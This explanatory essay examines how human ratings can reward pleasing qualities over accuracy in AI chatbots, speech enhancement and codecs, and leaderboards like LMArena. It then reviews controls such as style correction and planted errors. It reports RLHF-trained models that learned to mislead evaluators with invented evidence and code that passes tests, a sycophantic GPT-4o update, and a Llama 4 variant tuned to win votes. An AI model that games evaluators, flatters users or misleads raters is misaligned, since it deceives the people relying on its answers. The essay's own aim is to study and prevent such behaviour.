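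Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

This is the best real example of the worry about ratings, because users preferred a version that its own maker soon judged to be worse, and a reward based on users' reactions probably helped to produce it. The users who gave ratings were also judging answers to their own questions, which Shapira and colleagues suspect makes sycophancy worse. The first explanation resembles Rod Elliott's report that almost everyone prefers a high output impedance at first and notices only later what is missing.

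OpenAI's accounts contain no figures, though, and the company called its diagnosis an early assessment. It didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs-up reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much that reward contributed. The accounts also don't show that users liked the model's errors. Users may have liked its warmth or its memory of earlier conversations, and put up with the errors.

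### More convincing without being more correct

A model could also earn higher ratings by making its errors harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that ordinary RLHF had this effect. In their main task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. A person with access to the passage then had three minutes to decide whether the model was right, and earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one.

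The researchers trained the model with two reward models, a general one based on people's votes between chatbots and one designed for this task. In a second experiment, models wrote computer programs, and student programmers had ten minutes to judge each program.

| Training reward | Rise in human approval, percentage points | Wrong answers that people accepted, before training | After training |
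|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent about as long on each answer as before, so the change wasn't due to laziness. They were judging correctness rather than which answer they liked, so simply asking raters about accuracy wouldn't have prevented this.

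The training had serious flaws, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut each passage to 482 tokens (words or pieces of words). The full passages averaged about 5,000, so the model usually didn't have the text it needed to work out the right answer. The reward models weren't given the passage at all and could score an argument only on whether it sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the resulting model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

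They then used a model that could read longer texts, had it reason before answering, and gave both it and the reward model the whole passage. Correctness rose along with the reward. When they cut the passage again but kept the other changes, correctness was much lower, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to depend on details of the set-up.

Chandna and colleagues corrected only the version with the general reward model, and didn't repeat the tests with people. They found a less severe flaw in the programming task, where about 30 percent of the problem descriptions were too long and were cut off at the end. In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers said they had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. They also said that cutting texts short is common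 in training software.

The critique doesn't dispute that people in the study accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained. But the study shows what training can do when neither the model nor the reward model has the facts, and a developer who gives both of them the facts may get a more accurate model. The original experiments support this. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

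### Warmth and errors

Raters could also encourage errors indirectly, by rewarding something else that makes a model less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether warmth has this effect. They rewrote the answers in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer without changing their content, then trained five language models to imitate the rewritten answers.

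The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. On plain questions, the original models had error rates of 4 to 35 percent, depending on the task, and the warm models' rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. It was 11.9 points when users said they were sad, compared with 6.8 for the same questions without personal remarks.

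Ordinary side effects of training don't seem to explain this. When the researchers trained two of the models on cold, direct versions of the same answers, those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception. Nature published a version of the study in April 2026, and the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) summarizes it.

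The study shows that training a model to copy a pleasant manner can also introduce errors, even if nobody chose them. It used neither ratings nor a reward model, so it isn't evidence that raters' preferences make assistants inaccurate. Ratings could have the same effect only if raters rewarded warmth, and Cheng and colleagues found that a warm style had no significant effect on how people rated advice. The warmth may be more likely to come from developers, some of whom deliberately give their assistants a warm personality.

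### What else the reward contains

It is unclear how much an assistant's training in 2026 relies on human comparisons. Ibrahim and colleagues described commercial developers' exact methods as varied and opaque, and in 2026 Fein and colleagues still called RLHF a popular method. In May 2025 OpenAI listed several factors in its rewards, including whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed its written rules for models, and whether users liked them, but it didn't say how much weight each had.

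Raters' tastes have no direct influence where a computer can check the result, for example by running a program or comparing a sum with the known answer, but the check has to be thorough. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, programs earned the reward by passing the two simplest tests for the problem, without any human rating. The model learned to write programs that looked right but failed on harder cases.

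Developers can write criteria that instruct a judge to ignore flattery, but a person or model still has to apply them. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update even though its written rules already discouraged sycophancy.

Another AI model can replace the human raters. Shapira and colleagues think their results support this, because it could keep human biases out of the reward. But the language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges rated flattery more favourably than people did, which is a reason to doubt this approach. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

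Human comparisons probably affect a model's style most. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says that it is still hard to state what RLHF adds to a model, and suggests that style is the most compelling way to understand it. If so, raters should have less influence on an assistant's arithmetic than on how it answers someone who asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister. No computer can check that answer, and people gave sycophantic advice higher ratings on questions of this kind.

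## AI-made sound and images that can be checked against an original

AI systems that restore a signal are the closest AI counterpart to an amplifier, because researchers can check their accuracy against an original, much as an engineer checks an amplifier's. For example, researchers add noise to a clean recording of speech and have the system remove it. They can then measure how far the result departs from the clean recording and separately ask listeners how good it sounds.

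Speech enhancement systems remove noise, echo and other faults from recordings. Neural speech codecs compress speech into very few bits and then reconstruct it. Super-resolution programs enlarge small pictures. Some of these systems are discriminative: they learn to keep their output close to the original. Others are generative: they learn what clean speech or sharp photographs are usually like and produce something similar. When noise has drowned out a word, a generative system may fill the gap with clear speech that nobody spoke. Researchers call this hallucination, the same term they use when a chatbot makes up a fact.

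### Why the most accurate result may not sound natural

Suppose a doctor leaves a message about a dose, and noise makes it impossible to tell "fifteen" from "fifty". One system might output a blur between the two words, which is never completely wrong but doesn't sound like speech. Another might output one word clearly, which sounds natural but may be the wrong dose.

Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that this conflict is general. They measured accuracy by the average difference between a system's output and the original, which they call distortion. Their term covers every kind of error, not only the tones an amplifier adds. They measured naturalness by how well an ideal judge could tell the system's outputs from real signals. The judge doesn't have the original, so an output can be perfectly natural and still be wrong.

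A small example shows the size of the conflict. Let the original signal x be a random number that follows a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the average) of 1. The system receives only y = x + n, where n is noise of the same kind, also with variance 1. If the system multiplies y by some number a, the mean squared error is:

error = (1 − a)² + a²

The error is smallest, at 0.50, when a is ½. Because y has a variance of 2, the estimate y/2 has a variance of 0.50, half that of real signals. This reduced variation is the numerical equivalent of a blur. An ideal judge shown one value, equally likely to be real or restored, could identify it correctly 58 percent of the time.

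Multiplying y by 0.71 instead restores the variance to 1, so the judge can only guess, but the error rises to 0.59. A system could also pick at random among the signals that might have produced y, choosing more likely ones more often. Its outputs would also look natural, but the random choice adds another 0.50 to the minimum error.

| Method | Variance of the output | Mean squared error | Ideal judge's success |
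|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate (y/2) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 58% |
| Rescaled estimate (0.71y) | 1.00 | 0.59 | 50% |
| Random plausible signal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Random signal that ignores y | 1.00 | 2.00 | 50% |

Blau and Michaeli proved that such a trade-off exists for every measure of error, provided the damage has destroyed some information. For squared error, they also proved that perfect naturalness never requires more than twice the smallest possible error. Starting from the most accurate result, the first gains in naturalness add the least error. In the example, raising a from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the error by only 0.02 but restores more than two-fifths of the missing variance.

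The theorem does not justify distortion in tube amplifiers. An amplifier receives its whole input and has no missing information to fill in, so it can be both accurate and natural.

The theorem doesn't establish what human raters like, either. It assumes an ideal judge, and Blau and Michaeli wrote that researchers were still working out which measure of naturalness best matches human perception. People may also mind a wrong word more than a little noise. The trade-off applies only to the best possible systems, so one that falls short of the limit can still become both more accurate and more natural.

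### Sharper pictures with larger errors

Blau and Michaeli compared 16 programs that enlarged photographs to four times their width and height. Each pixel becomes sixteen, so the program has to supply most of the fine detail. Among the programs closest to the limit, those whose pictures scored as more natural on an automatic measure also had larger errors. This was true for all six measures of error they tried.

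In an earlier study that Blau and Michaeli cite, human raters gave very high scores to SRGAN, a generative program that produces sharp texture. None of the six measures of error was consistent with those ratings. The raters evidently preferred natural-looking pictures with invented detail to blurrier but more accurate ones.

That preference is sensible for many photographs. Most people don't care whether each blade of grass in a holiday picture is in the right place, but they would care about an invented digit on a number plate. The programs date from 2018 or earlier, so the comparison is better evidence of what raters like than of how well today's programs perform.

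### Clean speech with the wrong words

The clearest evidence from listening tests comes from the 2025 URGENT challenge, a competition for speech enhancement systems described in *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (Saijo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Crowdworkers heard each enhanced clip without the original and rated its overall quality on a five-point scale. A speech recogniser transcribed the clips, and the organisers counted how many characters it got right.

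The organisers first collected ratings for English. *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing* (Sach, Fu and colleagues, 2025) added German, Chinese and Japanese, with eight ratings for each clip. The table compares the unprocessed recordings with system 1, a discriminative system that won the competition, and system 13, which is purely generative.

| Language | Listeners' score: unprocessed | System 1 | System 13 | Characters correct: unprocessed | System 1 | System 13 |
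|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.13 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 70.3% | 79.2% | 68.0% |
| German | 1.92 | 3.06 | 3.23 | 76.8% | 82.0% | 74.0% |
| Chinese | 1.84 | 3.16 | 3.33 | 69.3% | 75.3% | 20.1% |
| Japanese | 1.73 | 3.00 | 3.11 | 74.5% | 75.1% | 36.8% |

In all four languages, listeners rated system 13 above system 1, even though the recogniser got fewer characters right from system 13's output than from the unprocessed recordings. In English, no other system got a higher rating. System 13 also changed people's voices the most, according to an automatic measure of speaker similarity. When the noise was loud, its Japanese output sometimes resembled English, which had dominated its training data.

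Listeners had no way of knowing that the words or the voice had changed. Saijo and colleagues concluded that a test like this can hardly penalize wrong words if the speech sounds natural. Listeners liked the clean speech, but the result doesn't show that they liked the wrong words. Similarly, a rater may like a confident answer without noticing its errors.

The Chinese and Japanese results are also less certain because Sach and colleagues couldn't be sure that the crowdworkers were native speakers. Their quality checks at first rejected 71 percent of the Japanese ratings, compared with 18 percent of the English ones. A rater who barely understands Japanese can't tell when the speech is nonsense. The English result is more reliable, but system 13's English output was only slightly less intelligible to the recogniser than the unprocessed recordings.

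Listeners could also get speech they liked with little loss of accuracy. System 3, which combined discriminative and generative stages, had the highest average rating across the four languages, at 3.39, compared with 3.34 for system 13 and 3.12 for system 1. On a measure of how closely individual speech sounds matched the original, system 3 scored 0.70, almost as high as system 1's 0.73 and well above system 13's 0.58.

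The unprocessed recordings scored only 0.49 on that measure, so by this standard system 13 brought the speech closer to the original, but the character counts suggest the opposite. Automatic measures can disagree like this because some recognisers handle noise much better than others, so finding out what people can understand requires asking them.

### What people could understand

In *Too Good to Be True* (De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026), twenty people transcribed recordings of English speech, which they could replay. Each person transcribed three recordings from every system, plus three clean ones and three noisy ones.

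All five enhancement systems made the noisy speech harder to understand. People got 95.1 percent of the words right in the clean recordings, 85.6 percent in the noisy ones, and between 69.0 and 81.2 percent after enhancement. SGMSE+, a generative system, did worst, yet a program that predicts human quality ratings gave it the highest score of the five, 3.46 out of 5, compared with 1.91 for the noisy speech.

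This shows that enhancement can mislead people as well as speech recognisers. However, the quality scores came from a program rather than listeners, and the researchers trained all five systems on one set of recordings and tested them on another. Systems trained on more varied speech might do better.

A program that predicts quality ratings does much the same job as a reward model. In the URGENT challenge, all three such programs ranked system 13 first. Training an enhancement system to get higher scores from these programs could make it hallucinate more, even though the programs had only learned to predict what listeners like.

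In another study, people gave the ratings, but the evidence of harm is weaker. De Groot, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech*, enhanced the speech of people with dysarthria, a condition in which weak or paralysed muscles make speech unclear. Two groups, of 11 and 12 listeners, rated the speech higher after processing by a generative system, but a speech recogniser's character error rate on dysarthric sentences rose from 22.7 to 40.9 percent.

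But the listeners had rated single words, not sentences, and the recogniser made fewer errors on dysarthric single words after enhancement. A conventional noise filter also raised the error rate on sentences to 38.2 percent, so generative methods weren't the only cause.

Other results show that a generative system can be both pleasant and accurate. In *StuPASE*, Rong, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested their own system on 1,000 artificially damaged recordings and had people rate 70 of the noisiest. Listeners gave it 4.19 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.59 for the next-best system. It also reduced a speech recogniser's word error rate from 14.7 to 11.6 percent. Adobe's commercial enhancer raised the error rate to 26.0 percent, even though a program that predicts quality ratings gave the enhancer's output 3.85, not far below the 4.28 it gave clean speech.

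StuPASE first identifies the speech sounds in a recording, then generates clean speech to match them. Without this guidance, its word error rate on echoing recordings rose from 7.9 to 36.4 percent. Pleasant speech and correct words therefore depend partly on different components, so a developer who measures only how pleasant the speech sounds may not notice that the words are wrong.

Systems that combine generative and discriminative methods did well again in the next URGENT challenge. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* that most of the leading entries were of this kind, and that they beat systems using only one method on automatic measures, both those that compare the output with an original and those that don't.

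### Changing the question

A codec can hallucinate even when the recording is clean, because compression discards information. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes an extension of Blau and Michaeli's trade-off between accuracy and naturalness that adds the number of bits as a third quantity. If there are too few bits to identify a speech sound, a generative codec may produce a different one that is equally clear.

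Ratings of quality alone can hide this. *SAC* (2025) told raters to judge mainly naturalness and perceived quality, and they gave a low-bitrate codec 3.94 out of 5 and the original recordings 3.98. These scores don't show whether the codec was also accurate, since a clearly spoken wrong word can sound as natural as the right one.

Letting raters hear the original turns the test into a fidelity test. For example, *LILAC* (2026) instructed 40 crowdworkers to play the original first, give 100 to any version they couldn't tell from the original, and subtract more points for larger differences. A change of voice then lowers the score even if the new voice is pleasant.

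Lechler and Balić (2025) warn in *MUSHRA-1S* that without an original, listeners miss outputs that sound excellent but are wrong. Their experiments instead tested how well listeners could distinguish codecs of similar quality. In one comparison, listeners who had the original gave two codecs significantly different ratings, while listeners without it did not. The first group also used a 100-point scale and the second a five-point scale, which may explain part of the difference in results.

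Non-experts can judge sound against an original. Lechler, Moradi and Balic (2025), in *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies*, gave the same comparisons of codecs to expert listeners and to crowdworkers on two websites. After screening out careless workers, they found that both crowds ranked the codecs in the same order as the experts. Scores from two programs that predict quality without an original correlated only weakly with the crowdworkers' ratings (0.18 and 0.21).

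The wording of the question matters even when the original is available. In *From Hallucination to Articulation*, Yi and Kim (2026) built a codec that used only 187.5 bits per second, nearly 700 times fewer than a 128-kilobit MP3. This was possible partly because the codec only had to reproduce one woman's voice. They trained three versions, which used different methods for preserving the words, and then ran two listening tests.

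In the first test, 11 audio experts rated how similar each version sounded overall to the original, and the three versions scored about the same. In the second, 18 English speakers rated how well the speech matched a written transcript, and their ratings differed clearly between the three versions. A speech recogniser's word error rates gave the same ranking, at 4.6, 7.1 and 11.2 percent.

The two groups differed in size and expertise, but the most likely explanation is that they were asked different questions. A few wrong speech sounds make little difference to how similar a whole sentence sounds, especially when the voice, rhythm and background are the same, but they matter much more to someone checking the words.

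Image researchers have also separated the questions. In *VHA* (2026), participants saw the original beside an enlarged version and rated how much content the program had invented or altered, ignoring differences in sharpness and noise. This test would penalize the invented texture that earned SRGAN its high ratings. In *Hallucination Score* (2025), people's ratings of invented content correlated only moderately with those of the AI model GPT-4o (0.54), and even less with standard measures of image error.

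When no clean original exists, raters can sometimes check AI output against the damaged recording. In *AuraSE* (2026), 15 experienced listeners compared enhanced speech with the noisy recording it came from. They were told to treat changed words or a changed speaker as hallucination. This comparison can expose obvious substitutions, but it works least well where noise hides the words, which is also where a system is most likely to invent some. The listeners also gave one combined score for clarity, accuracy, noise and distortion, so very clean sound could make up for a wrong word.

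Comparing two restored versions with each other doesn't solve the problem. In *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2026* (2026), listeners compared pairs of enhanced clips from the latest URGENT systems on a scale from −3 to +3. A listener who hears "fifteen" in one clip and "fifty" in the other knows that at least one is wrong, but not which. Someone comparing two chatbot answers about a medicine has the same difficulty.

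### Why most AI text has no original

Enhancing a speech recording has one correct result, the speech as the person spoke it, but a question about a medicine has many correct answers of different lengths. A good answer may share hardly any wording with an expert's answer, so similarity between the two is a poor measure of accuracy. A rater has to check what the answer claims, and many requests, such as those for advice about a quarrel, have no agreed answer to check against.

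Outside the laboratory, there is often no original to check a restoration system's output against either. Of the 840 clips in the final test of the 2026 URGENT challenge, 480 were real recordings, and Li and colleagues could ask only that the enhanced versions be of high quality. Researchers had the originals for the other 360 because they had added the damage themselves. They can similarly test a chatbot with questions whose answers they already know, but most of what people ask a chatbot isn't of that kind.

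Summaries and translations come closer because they have a source text. But a summary is supposed to leave things out, so the rater has to decide which differences are errors. Checking also takes much longer. The speech clips Lechler and colleagues used lasted about six seconds, so a listener could play one and its original in 15 seconds. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people who had three minutes to check an argument against a long passage often missed the errors.

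## How to stop pleasing qualities from counting as accuracy

Websites that rank AI models by public vote already use versions of several controls from listening tests. The best known is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one answer, a tie or "both bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

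Hiding the maker's name removes the effect of a company's reputation, which can be large, as Toole and Olive found when they let listeners see the loudspeakers. But voters still see the answer's tone and length, so a cheerful or impressively long answer sways them as easily as it would if they knew who made it.

### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 reached second place on LMArena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who tried Meta's public version soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the version on the leaderboard, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental.

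LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, and often used emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also said it was updating its rules. In Meta's defence, it had labelled the model experimental, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that LMArena didn't specifically forbid customized versions.

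LMArena then tested the public version, which did worse than older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AI News. Voters didn't know which model was which, so Meta's name can't explain the experimental version's success. Its style probably explains much of that success, though the two versions may have differed in other ways too. The votes don't show which version was more accurate.

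### Correcting for length and formatting

Level matching stops an amplifier from winning because it is louder. A website can't set two answers to equal length without rewriting them, so it estimates how much length helps and takes that into account. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group behind Chatbot Arena, describes the method. The site normally gives each model a strength, β, chosen to fit the votes under the Bradley–Terry rule. The correction adds a term for each feature of style:

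P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(βA − βB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)))

Each z measures how far ahead answer A is in one feature. For length, it starts as:

(length of A − length of B)/(length of A + length of B)

This is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens but only 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500, where twenty extra tokens are hardly noticeable. LMSYS then rescales each difference so that the features are comparable, and finds the values of β and γ that best fit all the votes together. If voters favour longer answers whichever model wrote them, the γ for length will be positive, and a model that wins because its answers are longer will get a lower β.

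In 2024 the coefficient γ was 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for lists, headers or bold type. Between two equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer would therefore win about 56 percent of the time. That small advantage was enough to change some models' rankings substantially.

Other sites make similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes one for a ranking based on users of the company's chat application. The French government's site, Compar:IA, lets visitors switch its correction on and off. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, recorded the effect of that correction on July 27, 2026.

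| Ranking | Model | Rank before correction | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| SEAL Showdown, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
| Compar:IA, 2026 | Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Compar:IA, 2026 | GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |

The correction adjusts only for the features someone thought to include. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added tone and emoji to LMArena's version. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64 percent of the time. After they corrected for style, tone and emoji, the experimental Llama 4 fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. The number of emoji made almost no difference by itself, so voters may have liked the cheerfulness that came with them.

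Scale AI also corrected for how long each answer took to load. Users watched both answers appear and tended to prefer the slower one. Scale AI suggests they may have associated the wait with deeper thought. Correcting for loading time alone moved the "thinking" version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. A website could remove this difference by holding back the faster answer until both were ready, much as David Clark equalized the gaps in his switch box.

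### When length is part of the answer

Turning up an amplifier adds nothing to the music, so level matching removes only an unfair advantage. Adjusting for the length of an answer can also remove a deserved advantage, because the extra text may be useful. If one answer names a single side effect of a medicine and another names all the serious ones, the second is longer and better. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, giving the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer longer and more likely to be right.

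If style corrections mainly removed bias, corrected rankings should agree better with tests of ability that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this using 127,092 French votes on 116 models. Their full correction, which covered vocabulary and sentence structure as well as length and formatting, moved 36 models by at least ten ranks. The uncorrected ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability. Correcting for formatting reduced this to 0.70, and the full correction reduced it to 0.64.

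Correcting for formatting also slightly lowered the correlation on each of the six other tests, though chance could explain each difference. The comparison with the Epoch index left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, the two models that moved furthest on the live site, so the corrections may still have improved their positions. But the study gives no general reason to treat a corrected ranking as a ranking of accuracy.

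An experiment with ten AI agents shows how hard it is to separate length from quality. Each agent trained a chat assistant from the same base model, and visitors to a conference and a website compared the assistants blind. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longer answer won 72 percent of the votes that picked a winner. It won 57 percent when the two answers were nearly the same length and 81 percent when it was more than 6.7 times as long. NVIDIA's own assistant led the best of the agents' assistants by 1,182 points to 1,161 before correction, but the two were level afterward.

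The agents then received the votes on their own assistants and had three more days to improve them. One assistant's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its corrected rating went from 207 points below that of NVIDIA's assistant to 35 below. If the correction had removed the whole effect of length, longer answers alone couldn't have narrowed the gap. The assistant may have improved in other ways, and 61 tokens may have been too few to answer many of the questions properly. Another assistant kept its place even though its answers became much shorter.

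With so few votes, the size of the correction was also uncertain. The γ for length was 0.17 in the first round and 0.39 in the second, while the γ for bold type fell from 0.22 to about zero. LMArena has far more votes, and its *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the corresponding values there have been fairly stable over time.

A closer equivalent of level matching is to keep the content the same and change only the style. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this to test reward models. They had a language model add a feature such as jargon to an answer, then had it rewrite the result to remove the feature. They compared these two versions so that both had been rewritten by the model, just as Keith Howard ran his clean copy through his distortion software. When they trained reward models to reject the versions with the added feature, disagreement with people's majority choices fell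 from 39.4 to 32.5 percent.

Developers can also correct a reward model after training. Fein and colleagues did so by changing the numbers with which the model represents an answer:

h′ = h − (p·h)p

Here h is the list of numbers for one answer, and p is the average difference between the lists for long and short correct answers, scaled to a length of 1. The subtraction removes the part of h that varies with answer length in this way. It reduced both the oldest model's bias towards long answers and the newer models' bias towards short ones. The same method reduced the penalty for hedging but didn't work well for sycophancy. Sycophancy seems too complicated for a single subtraction and may need a dedicated penalty, such as the one Shapira and colleagues proposed.

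### Ties, repeats and the left-hand answer

AI rating projects can run a check similar to Moir's trials with identical amplifiers by showing people the same pair of answers again later, with the sides swapped. Someone who chooses the left-hand answer both times is responding to its position or guessing.

Public sites can detect this bias only in their vote totals. On Compar:IA, the first of the two models won 49.94 percent of the votes that picked a winner, so position made no noticeable difference. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports two biases in battles that the site starts in the middle of an ordinary chat. Voters favoured the model on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. In May 2026 Arena added a term for each bias to its formula.

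Arena also discards the rare battles that accidentally pair a model with itself. These battles could show how often people state a preference between two equally capable models, although the two answers would usually be worded differently.

A "tie" option lets voters say they have no preference. In the first round of the experiment by Huang and colleagues, people chose a tie in 12 percent of accepted votes and "both are bad" in 10 percent. Moir's listeners had no preference in nearly two-thirds of their comparisons, so differences between AI answers seem much easier to notice than differences between good amplifiers.

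The formula counts both a tie and "both are bad" as half a win for each model. This is reasonable for ranking models against each other, but it treats two excellent answers about a medicine the same as two dangerous ones. A developer who wants accuracy should count the "both are bad" votes separately.

Reward models need a similar test, because they can score one correct answer far above another for no good reason. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) included questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model did well if it scored every right answer above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong was larger than the gaps among the right answers. The leading models mostly scored between about 67 and 91 out of 100.

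### Planting answers that are known to be right or wrong

Most planted answers in AI rating resemble the muffled copies in a MUSHRA test more than the hidden original. Huang and colleagues occasionally made one of the two answers off-topic, and voters passed 100 of 102 of these checks in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second. Such checks catch people who vote without reading, but not someone who reads carefully and doesn't know that a dose in the answer is wrong.

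To measure that, a project has to plant subtle errors. Malik and colleagues did this for reward models, partly by telling language models to answer real users' questions with small factual mistakes. Two AI judges then classified the answers independently, and the researchers kept only those on which the judges agreed. Each reward model had to pick the accurate answer from four. The best of the leading models succeeded 87 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Both judges could have missed the same error, so some answers labeled accurate may have contained mistakes.

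Planted errors would also work for human raters, and would directly estimate d, the share of errors that raters notice. But a project would need many of them to estimate d for one rater. If a rater catches about half of 25 planted errors, their true rate could easily be 20 percentage points higher or lower. Pooling results from many raters gives a precise average much sooner, and can show which kinds of error they usually miss.

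### Experts, critiques and search

Training made Sean Olive's listeners stricter and more consistent. Expert raters have a different advantage because they already know some of the facts. For example, the researchers who voted in SciArena marked answers down for irrelevant citations, while ordinary users rewarded such citations.

General education doesn't seem to offer the same protection. Of the users of Scale AI's application, 89 percent had a college degree, and more than half had an advanced or professional one. Even so, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67 percent of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20 percent of the time. Some of the longer answers were no doubt better. Arena's "Expert" ranking, introduced in November 2025, selects questions for their depth and specificity but doesn't screen voters for qualifications.

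Experts are expensive and know only their own subjects, so a project may prefer to help ordinary raters find errors. The simplest help is a search engine, but the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed most errors in ordinary answers even though they were told to use one. Letting raters search isn't enough if their pay rewards speed or if nothing in the answer looks suspicious.

A written critique can tell the rater where to look. Another person or an AI model lists the suspected errors in each answer, and the rater decides which to believe. However, critiques can also raise false alarms. Suppose that a critique flags the wrong answer with probability d and the correct one with probability f, and that raters trust it. If it flags only one answer, they pick the other. If it flags both or neither, they pick the more pleasing wrong answer with probability q. The wrong answer wins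 with probability:

(1 − d) × f + [d × f + (1 − d) × (1 − f)] × q

Suppose q is 0.7. Raters who catch a fifth of the errors without help, and raise no false alarms, choose the wrong answer 56 percent of the time. A critic that flags 60 percent of wrong answers and 10 percent of correct ones lowers that rate to 33 percent. But a critic that flags 40 percent of both raises the rate from 56 to 60 percent, even though it catches twice as many errors as the raters did alone. Critics therefore have to be tested on correct answers as well as wrong ones.

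The RewardBench 2 results suggest that AI models could be useful critics, since the best could usually pick out the accurate answer. But Malik and colleagues didn't test whether critiques from AI models would help human raters. An AI critic may also be biased towards pleasing answers, like the language models that favoured flattery in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study. Raters would be safer with a critique that quotes the medicine's leaflet than with one that only calls the answer wrong.

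Asking raters to write their own critiques makes their judgements easier to check. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) required five annotators to explain in writing why an answer was unsatisfactory. A separate person oversaw rewrites of those answers using the notes. Of 2,830 pairs, 156 needed rewriting, and 26 of those needed it again.

### Asking about accuracy and liking separately

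Rating projects can ask raters to score accuracy and liking separately, much as Roger Kirk asked his students about fidelity separately from pleasantness. But this helps only if how much raters like an answer doesn't affect their accuracy scores, and the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study didn't fully separate the facts from their general impression.

Ma and colleagues' annotators did better. They were given pairs of answers in which a language model had written one answer to meet a particular user's wishes and the other to avoid meeting them. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 for factuality, relevance, helpfulness and fit with those wishes. The average score for fit fell from about 4.9 for the first kind of answer to about 1.5 for the second, but factuality fell only from about 5.0 to 4.6. So the annotators mostly judged factuality separately from fit, and some of the small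 drop in factuality may reflect a real difference in accuracy.

This task was easier than rating ordinary answers because the annotators had a list of the user's wishes to check against. The researchers had also improved the answers that annotators criticized, so almost all of them were accurate by the end. The study doesn't show whether the annotators would have given a low factuality score to a delightful but false answer.

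Separate scores also let a developer decide how much a pleasing manner should count. If the developer adds the scores together, a high liking score can make up for an error. To prevent this, the developer can give no reward to any answer that fails on accuracy and use the liking score only to choose among the rest. This method still won't catch errors that nobody notices.

### Automatic checks

A distortion meter gives the same reading whether or not anyone enjoys the sound. Computers can check some AI answers just as impersonally. They can test programs, check calculations and verify every step of a proof written in a formal language. RewardBench 2 used short programs to check whether answers followed instructions such as "answer without the letter u".

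Facts are harder to check automatically. Software has to pick out each claim, find a reliable source and check whether the claim matches it, and the last step usually requires another AI model. Much advice and creative writing contains nothing definite to check.

Automatic checks can cover more of an assistant's work for some users than for others. In the first round of voting reported by Huang and colleagues, held partly at an AI conference, about 41 percent of classifiable questions concerned facts, mathematics, reasoning puzzles or code. Among users of Scale AI's application, coding made up 12.4 percent of requests and reasoning 4.0 percent.

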